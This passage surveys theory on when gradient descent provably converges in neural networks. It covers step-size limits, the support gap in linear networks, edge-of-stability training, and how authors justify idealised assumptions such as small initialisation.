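The width requirement is mild compared with those in kernel proofs. One feedforward layer near the output must have more than Nd neurons, which is 10,000 for 1,000 examples with ten outputs, but the other layers can be narrow. Wang says this bound may not be sharp. The determinant calculation uses only N neurons, so a width slightly above N would probably be enough. The inputs must also have a joint probability density, which excludes text made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

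The dissipative condition holds for any differentiable loss when ρ = R/ε. But R depends on ρ, and substituting one formula into the other gives an R of about 4L(θ₀)/(δε) when ε is small. The permitted step size shrinks as a power of R.

The two-weight network is outside Wang's class, but it illustrates the formulas. With a start at (0.01, 0.01), the origin as θ*, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the default ρ gives a radius of 200, although the weights move a distance of only 1.4. The maximum step size is then below 10⁻¹³. The best ρ for this loss reduces the radius to about 17 and raises the maximum step size to about 10⁻⁷. Liang and Montúfar found that the exact step-size limit for this start is 1.

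Wang shows that, under Xavier initialisation and some further assumptions, the permitted step size need not shrink as the largest width grows. It scales as (1 + √(rL))^(−q), where L is now the number of layers, r is the largest of the weight matrices' smaller dimensions, and q is an unspecified power. With r = 1,024 and 24 layers, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ if q is 2 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ if q is 6.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because near a saddle its conclusion can hold before training begins. At (0.001, 0.001), the two-weight network has a gradient norm of about 0.0014, already below a tolerance of 0.01, but its loss is still almost ½.

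The bound on the squared gradients is enough to guarantee a small gradient. If the gradient exceeds ε for k steps, then kε² is at most 2L(θ₀)/(δη), which limits k. The PL-type inequality implies that any stationary point outside the bad set fits the data perfectly. Wang notes that training may still approach a stationary point inside the bad set, as the two-weight network does when initialised at (0.01, −0.01).

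There is also no uniform rate at which the loss approaches zero. Under the theorem, each step multiplies the loss by a factor below 1, but these factors may approach 1 as μ shrinks. For example, if the factors are 1 − 1/s² for s = 2, 3, 4 and so on, their infinite product is ½, so the loss never drops below half its starting value.

Even where convergence is certain, it can be extremely slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a two-neuron ReLU network trained to separate the points −1 and 1, starting after it already classified both correctly. The best decision boundary is at 0. They prove that, from almost every such start, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln t with small steps, so halving the distance requires roughly squaring the training time, in suitable units. The loss falls much faster,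 roughly as 1/t, so the slow convergence affects robustness to changed inputs rather than training error.

### Exponential convergence for linear networks

Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, obtain a much stronger conclusion by removing the activation function. Their network has n neurons, each with an incoming weight vector uᵢ and an outgoing one vᵢ, and computes the matrix

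S = (1/n) Σ vᵢuᵢᵀ.

The factor 1/n puts the network in the rich regime when its weights start at order 1. The loss, as a function of S, must be smooth and satisfy a PL inequality with constant κ. For squared error, κ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x.

Let wᵢ be the vector formed by joining uᵢ and vᵢ, and let Σ be the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the neurons. Let J be the diagonal matrix with +1 for every incoming coordinate and −1 for every outgoing one. The support gap is g = a₊ + a₋, where a₊ is the largest a for which Σ − aJ has no negative eigenvalues, and a₋ is the largest a for which Σ + aJ has none.

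Gradient flow preserves both numbers. Throughout training, the incoming block of Σ therefore has no eigenvalue below a₊, and the outgoing block has none below a₋. These blocks determine how fast a gradient with respect to S lowers the loss, and adding the two bounds gives

excess loss at time t ≤ e^(−2κgt) × excess loss at the start.

The mean-field theorem of Chizat and Bach also lets the neurons move freely, but it assumes that the flow converges, whereas here convergence is part of the conclusion.

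With one input and one output, the gap has a simple formula. Let p, q and r be the averages of u², v² and uv over the neurons. Then

g = √((p − q)² + 4(pq − r²)).

For a single neuron, the second term is zero and g is |u² − v²|, which gives the same rate that Min, Tarmoun and colleagues found for unbalanced starts. With more neurons, the second term is positive unless all the pairs (uᵢ, vᵢ) lie on one line through the origin. When the target is 1, a single neuron that starts at (0.01, −0.01) converges to the saddle. If a second neuron starts at (0.01, 0.01), the gap is 0.0002 and the network reaches the target.

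Training can succeed without a positive gap. For example, a single neuron initialised at (0.01, 0.01) has no gap and still converges. But some initialisations without a gap fail. If the target connects an input to an output and every neuron starts with zero weight on both, those weights stay at zero.

### When does a random start have a gap?

Any start in which the vectors wᵢ span the whole space has a positive gap. Independent Gaussian weights do this with probability 1 once there are at least as many neurons as inputs and outputs combined. To keep a fraction 1 − ε of the gap of an infinitely wide network, with probability at least 1 − δ, Zhang and Peyré require

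n ≥ Cε⁻²(d_in + d_out + log(2/δ))

for Gaussian weights of equal variance, where C is an unspecified constant. The number of training examples does not appear. Starting one layer at zero and drawing only the other at random reduces d_in + d_out to the smaller of the two dimensions.

A narrow network with one output, D inputs and at most D/16 neurons has no gap at Gaussian initialisation, with probability exponentially close to 1. For images with 784 pixels, this covers networks of up to 49 neurons. Zhang and Peyré point out that the lack of a gap doesn't settle whether such networks converge.

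The theorem sets no upper or lower limit on the size of the starting weights, but the guaranteed rate depends on their size. If Σ starts at σ² times the identity, the gap is 2σ² and the guaranteed rate is 4σ²κ. With κ = 1, the guaranteed rate for the two neurons above is 0.0004, which is far too pessimistic and matches the figure for the two-weight network at (0.01, 0.01).

This looseness matters much more with finite steps. Gradient descent preserves the gap only approximately, so the proof must bound the accumulated error over all of training. It allows the weights to grow by a factor of up to e^I, where I = 4√(starting excess loss/κ)/g, and the permitted step size contains factors of e^(−2I) and e^(−4I). The table shows the resulting values for one input, one output and the loss ½(S − 1)².

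| σ | Guaranteed rate | Step size the theorem allows | Largest stable step size at the flow's end point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 400 | 0.0015 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 3 × 10⁻²⁴⁵ | 1 |

So the theorem covers every starting scale for gradient flow, but for gradient descent it effectively requires a large enough start. Some limit on the step size is unavoidable, though. Zhang and Peyré show that with σ = 1 and a step size of 1, two steps take every weight to exactly zero, where training stops.

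The flow result extends to deep linear residual networks, but only if the residual weights stay bounded. A positive gap in every layer does not ensure this. In a case like Shamir's, where identical layers start at the identity and must learn multiplication by −1, every layer can have a gap of 2 and the output still converges to 0.

### Why small steps conflict with practice

On a quadratic loss with curvature a, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is larger than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time and diverge. For a network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. A proof based on smoothness bounds the sharpness below 2/η along the whole path, so every step lowers the loss.

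Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step. The sharpness usually rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability. When they reduced the step size during training, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit.

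Choosing a smaller step size avoids the problem in principle, but it can require many more training steps. When a VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size that stays stable throughout must be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and would need at least 16,622 steps. Training with a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps.

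Cohen and colleagues conclude that smoothness-based proofs can't describe gradient descent at reasonable step sizes on such networks. Their conclusion applies to Wang's theorem, in which the loss falls at every step until the gradient is below the tolerance.

The conflict is smaller for the kernel proofs within their own regime. Under the scaling that leads to a constant kernel, the Hessian hardly changes in very wide networks, so the sharpness doesn't rise much. Cohen and colleagues also saw it rise less in wider and shallower networks and on easier tasks. Their precise finding applies only to full-batch training. With small random batches, the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, although larger steps still lead to flatter regions.

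### Convergence with larger steps

In the two-weight network, training can converge even after an unstable start. The minimum nearest to (10, 0) is (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is about 100, so a step size of 0.03 is too large for training to converge there. Starting from (10, 0) with this step size, the product uv swings between positive and negative values, and the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 409 within six steps. These swings shrink the larger weight. By the eighth step the product is falling steadily towards 1, and training ends at a minimum with a sharpness of about 7.5.

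That is far below the limit of 2/η, which is 67 here, whereas real networks stay close to it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function, (x²y² − 1)², that behaves more like real networks. It proves that, in a large local region, gradient descent on this function converges to a point with sharpness just below 2/η.

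Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, generalises this to losses of the form l(xy). Suppose l has a minimum at z* with positive curvature, and that its derivatives there satisfy

α = 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ > 0.

If η is small enough and training starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η, gradient descent converges. The product xy first settles into an oscillation between two values, one on each side of z*. The gradients on the two sides have opposite signs, and each pair of steps slightly reduces x² + y², which lowers the sharpness until the oscillation dies out. If the start is not too close to the limit, the final sharpness is about

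2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α.

For Zhu and colleagues' function, this is 2/η − 8η. For the squared error in the two-weight network, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

In classification the loss often has no finite minimum, because larger weights always make correct answers more confident. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear classifiers on separable data, where the curvature falls as the weights grow. It introduces the idea with the loss e^(−x)y². Each step multiplies y by 1 − 2ηe^(−x), so y oscillates and grows while x is below ln η. Each step also raises x by ηe^(−x)y², so larger oscillations push x faster towards the stable region above ln η.

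For logistic and cross-entropy losses on symmetric data, Tarmoun and colleagues derive explicit convergence rates for the weights from this. They say that Damian and colleagues' earlier account of self-stabilisation explains the mechanism more generally, but that it gives no rates and its assumptions have only numerical support. Gan adds that instability is temporary in the separable case because the sharpness eventually vanishes.

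These proofs allow large steps but only for restricted models, whereas Wang covers realistic architectures if the steps are restricted. Some work falls between these approaches. Gan cites a 2024 analysis by Cai and colleagues of an unstable phase followed by a stable one in two-layer nonlinear networks with logistic loss.

| Work | Condition dropped | What replaces it | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
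| Wang | small start; little movement; great width in every layer | analytic blocks; one layer wider than Nd; inputs with a density; small steps | gradient below a tolerance, from almost every start |
| Zhang and Peyré | small start; little movement; balanced layers | linear network; positive support gap; for gradient descent, very small steps | exponential convergence to the lowest loss |
| Chizat and Bach | little movement; small start | infinitely many neurons covering every direction; a flow that converges | the limit is a global minimum |
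| Liang and Montúfar | a loss that falls at every step | a product of two factors with squared error | convergence from almost every start below an exact step-size limit |
| Gan | sharpness below 2/η | loss l(xy) with α > 0; start near a minimum | convergence, with final sharpness just below 2/η |
| Tarmoun and colleagues | sharpness below 2/η | linear classifier; symmetric separable data | explicit rates for the weights |

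## How do authors defend the conditions, and do the defences hold?

Most convergence theorems contain at least one condition that ordinary training does not meet. Authors usually defend such a condition in a sentence or two, and the same few reasons recur. Some call the condition a convenience, or a limiting case that exposes a mechanism. Others point out that networks learn features when they start small, that practitioners already start small, or that a random start almost always satisfies the condition.

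### Conditions that authors call technical

In a presentation of their ReLU theorem, Min, Mallada and Vidal call small initialisation and class separation "critical" and balanced initialisation "technical". In their paper, they explain that balance simplifies the equations and that many earlier works assume it. They ran their experiments without balance, starting from independent Gaussian weights.

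Dropping the condition is the right kind of test, and the neurons aligned as predicted. However, the experiment on handwritten digits also broke both critical conditions. The separation condition must hold for every pair of images, so a single exception leaves the theorem without a threshold. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that neurons align before they grow, but not the proof. Contrary to the theory, alignment weakened once the loss began to fall. Min and colleagues suspect that the imperfect separation forced some neurons to fit examples from the other class.

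Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, defend balance with an argument rather than an experiment. They study a two-layer linear network with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, in which every training example has its own input coordinate. They assume that the conserved difference between the layers' squared sizes is zero, and call this assumption mild because a small initialisation makes the difference nearly zero anyway.

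This argument works well for the end of training. The weights grow without limit under this loss, so any fixed difference between layers eventually becomes negligible. The argument is weaker for the beginning, because shrinking the initial weights does not make the layers more equal relative to their size until they begin to grow.

In other problems, balance affects whether training succeeds. On Boursier and Flammarion's three-point dataset, training from a small balanced start converges to a straight line that doesn't fit the data, whereas some unbalanced starts reach zero loss. Balance also affects the kind of point where training gets stuck. From a balanced start, that point can be a saddle, because some neurons may have shrunk to zero and a small change to one of them would lower the loss. If every outgoing weight starts strictly larger in magnitude than its neuron's incoming weight vector,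 the point is a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss. Boursier and Flammarion similarly note that the differentiable activation assumed in Chizat and Bach's global convergence theorem looks like a technical condition but helps to rule out this failure.

Artificial assumptions matter less when the aim is to disprove a general claim. Garrod and colleagues arrange the starting weights using a Hadamard matrix, a patterned matrix of plus and minus ones, which restricts the number of classes to powers of two. Independent Gaussian weights would never have this pattern. But with eight or more classes, it let them construct starting weights from which the network at first moves away from the arrangement it eventually reaches. One such example is enough to show that progress need not be steady, though it doesn't show how often this happens. Their analysis suggests that ordinary starting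 weights near zero lead training away from these paths.

### Limits, as in physics

Simon and colleagues defend idealised conditions more broadly, by analogy with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles but which describes real parcels of gas accurately. They list infinite width and small initialisation among the limits that could play the same role for neural networks. They write that many theorists regard practical networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer approximates a continuous equation on a grid. They call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. It would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained any other way.

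The infinite-width limit has already proved useful when the weights scale in the right way. Simon and colleagues think the kernel limit is the wrong one to study, because the network's features stay fixed in it. The limit in which features change led to the maximal update parametrisation, which lets engineers tune training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

Whether a limit is informative depends on how quickly real systems approach it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so random fluctuations in its averages are less than one part in ten billion. In an average over 10,000 neurons, they are about 1 per cent. Networks approach the small-initialisation limit much more slowly, because the waiting time near zero often grows only logarithmically as the starting scale shrinks. In the limit, the time the two-weight network spends learning is negligible compared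 with its wait near the saddle. When both weights start at 0.01, their product takes 4.6 time units to reach ½ and 2.2 to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the target, so the climb takes about half as long as the wait. When they start at 10⁻⁶⁰, it takes 1.6 per cent as long.

In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use that starting scale in a simulation, and they acknowledge that the limit is not practical in real applications.

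Only some predictions still hold at larger initialisation scales. Suppose a balanced linear network has two directions to learn, with strengths 1 and 0.9. Starting from 10⁻⁶⁰, it learns the stronger one about 15 time units earlier, so the loss falls in two clear steps. Starting from 0.01, the gap is only 0.45 time units and the steps merge, although the stronger direction still comes first. In experiments, Garrod and colleagues still saw their two stages of training from a standard starting scale, but alignment was much slower. In language models, Hang and colleagues saw pronounced condensation when the weights started at 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, and none at the standard 1/√d. A theory of condensation may therefore describe training from the smaller scale but not from the standard one.

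The order in which a theorem takes its limits can change its conclusion. Zhao and colleagues first let the training time go to infinity and then let the starting scale go to zero. In the opposite order, the network never learns anything. For instance, with a starting scale of 10⁻⁶⁰, the product in the two-weight network is still below 10⁻³³ after 100 time units.

Simon and colleagues warn that when limits are taken in two different quantities, the order can change the result. Boursier and Flammarion give an example with leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. On the three-point data, a sufficiently wide network with a fixed starting scale λ can fit the points, but at any fixed width, a small enough λ produces the straight line again. Saying that a network is wide and its initialisation small therefore doesn't fully specify the regime.

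Details of the initialisation can also affect the solution even as its scale goes to zero. Zhao and colleagues proved that diagonal linear networks of any depth, started infinitesimally small, minimise a weighted sum of absolute coefficients. The weights in this sum are equal for two-layer networks, but with three or more layers they depend on the relative sizes and signs of the network's initial weights.

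Suppose a three-layer network is trained on one example with features (1, 1.5) and label 1. The first feature's three weights start in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 and the second's in the ratio 2 : 2 : −1. Their formula gives a positive coefficient a penalty of 0.60 per unit on the first feature and 1.21 on the second, so training uses only the first feature, although the second is stronger. Changing the sign of one tiny weight makes training use only the second. Two-layer networks use the stronger feature from almost every starting point.

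The comparison with physics also supports a different kind of result from most convergence theorems. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, and that it should eventually explain its interim assumptions from first principles. This is a good reason to study training near zero, but a weak one for accepting an exponentially small threshold derived by combining the slowest possible neuron with the fastest.

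### How small must a network start to learn features?

Boursier and Flammarion argue, as many do, that small initialisations are worth studying because they are associated with feature learning. The student-teacher experiment of Chizat and colleagues supports that link.

The argument fails because networks also learn features from larger initialisations. Ordinary image networks do so, as do networks under the maximal update parametrisation. A small initialisation also doesn't guarantee that a network learns enough features, as the failure on the three-point data shows.

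Feature learning also requires a much smaller reduction in the initial weights than many theorems do. In the earlier map of starting scales, a two-layer network with 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs had a largest possible output of 20 under the He rule and about 1 at the boundary of the lazy region. Dividing the weights in both layers by about 4.5 closes that gap, though this figure is rough because the boundary is strictly defined only for infinite width. Studying feature learning can justify a reduction of about this size, but not a further reduction of several hundred orders of magnitude, which makes the alignment phase long enough to analyse.

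### Two meanings of "small"

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi call the assumptions of both kernel and mean-field theory "idealized and non-realistic". They object that kernel theory requires large random initialisation, and that networks trained this way typically generalise worse than those used in practice. They also object that mean-field theory requires unrealistically wide networks. They conclude that neither theory can fully explain the success of overparameterised models or guide practitioners. They describe gradient descent from small random initialisation as arguably the most widely used learning algorithm in modern machine learning.

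Their criticism of the widths is fair, and later experiments support their point about generalisation. But several kernel proofs use He initialisation, so the initialisations they call large include a standard one. Their own theorem needs a much smaller initialisation than "small" usually means. For a condition number of 10, its threshold is more than a thousand orders of magnitude below a standard initialisation, so the appeal to practice does not support the theorem's condition.

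The appeal works better for the 2026 theorem that Soltanolkotabi proved with Tinaz and Xie for a two-neuron ReLU network. That theorem requires initial weights that are smaller than standard by only a fixed factor.

Hang and colleagues strongly support small initialisation. They estimate that, with their changes to the architecture, initialising at 1/d increases effective model size by about 79 per cent. They also urge software developers to make 1/d the default instead of 1/√d, which they treat as the current standard.

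### What "with high probability" covers

Min and colleagues' probabilistic argument is convincing. Their initialisation is unusual only in its size and balance. Its directions are random in the ordinary way, so a few neurons of each sign are enough to make it very likely that some survive alignment.

Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a class of random schemes almost surely satisfies the starting condition of their theorem on linear attention. But these schemes draw only one block at random. The theorem requires zeros elsewhere, and independent Gaussian weights have probability zero of matching them. Zhang and colleagues justify the pattern on the grounds that it balances the two layers.

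They also mention evidence that, in trained vision transformers, the product of the key and query matrices is nearly a multiple of the identity. This supports their simplified layer, which can represent such a product. However, the evidence concerns the end of training and does not show that training from an ordinary initialisation would reach this form.

A higher probability of success can also require a much smaller initialisation. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi prove a second version of their theorem for models with fewer than twice as many columns as the true rank. Here the permitted starting scale depends on the acceptable risk of failure. With one surplus column, cutting the main term in that risk by a factor of 100 shrinks the permitted scale by a factor of about three million if the condition number is 1, and about 3 × 10²⁴ if it is 2.

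Random initialisation alone is not enough to defend a condition, because random starts can be bad with high probability. Shamir's networks with one weight per layer, for example, train exponentially slowly from almost every Xavier initialisation.

### Can an experiment contradict the theorem?

In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) criticises idealised theory more generally, arguing that theorems about idealised limits rarely predict anything observable in real models, so experiments can't refute them. Diaz-Rodriguez calls this the transfer gap and proposes deriving a "signature" from each idea, a pattern that should appear in a realistic network if the idea is right. An experiment would then look for that pattern and include at least one case in which it should weaken or disappear.

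The objection is especially strong against starting thresholds. A threshold such as Min and colleagues' is a sufficient condition, so the theorem stands whether training succeeds or fails above it. Only a failure below the threshold would contradict the theorem, and for 100 examples the permitted weights are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

Other parts of the theory can be tested. Min and colleagues varied the separation μ and found, as predicted, that neurons aligned more slowly when μ was small. A further experiment could measure how the largest starting scale at which alignment succeeds changes as the number of examples grows. If that scale fell only slowly, the exponential threshold would reflect the proof method more than the network's behaviour.

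Diaz-Rodriguez gives kernel theory as one example of an idea with a good signature. The signature is that a network should follow its linear approximation early in training, more closely if it is wider, and then depart from it as its features change. Experiments have found this pattern, but early agreement is not enough for a convergence proof, so the pattern can appear even when the proof's condition fails.

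Diaz-Rodriguez credits theory with conceptual precision, but argues that reviewers often treat intricate mathematics as a sign of depth. They may also reject a clear idea because it lacks a strong theorem in an idealised setting, the paper argues. If so, authors may assume some conditions partly because they make a publishable theorem possible.

### Questions for reading a convergence theorem

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, examines each theory by asking what it controls, under which assumptions, and what it leaves out. For convergence theorems, these can become more specific questions:

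- Does the theorem guarantee a low loss, a small gradient, or only something about a limit?
- What starting scale, width and number of steps does it require for a realistic problem, including any constants in the appendix?
- Could the usual random initialisation satisfy the condition, or does the theorem fix some weights by hand?
- Is there an example in which training fails because the condition does not hold?
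- If there are several limits, in what order does the theorem take them, and how close to them are real networks?
- Did any experiment drop one assumption while keeping the others?
- What measurement would show that the proof's mechanism is not the one at work?
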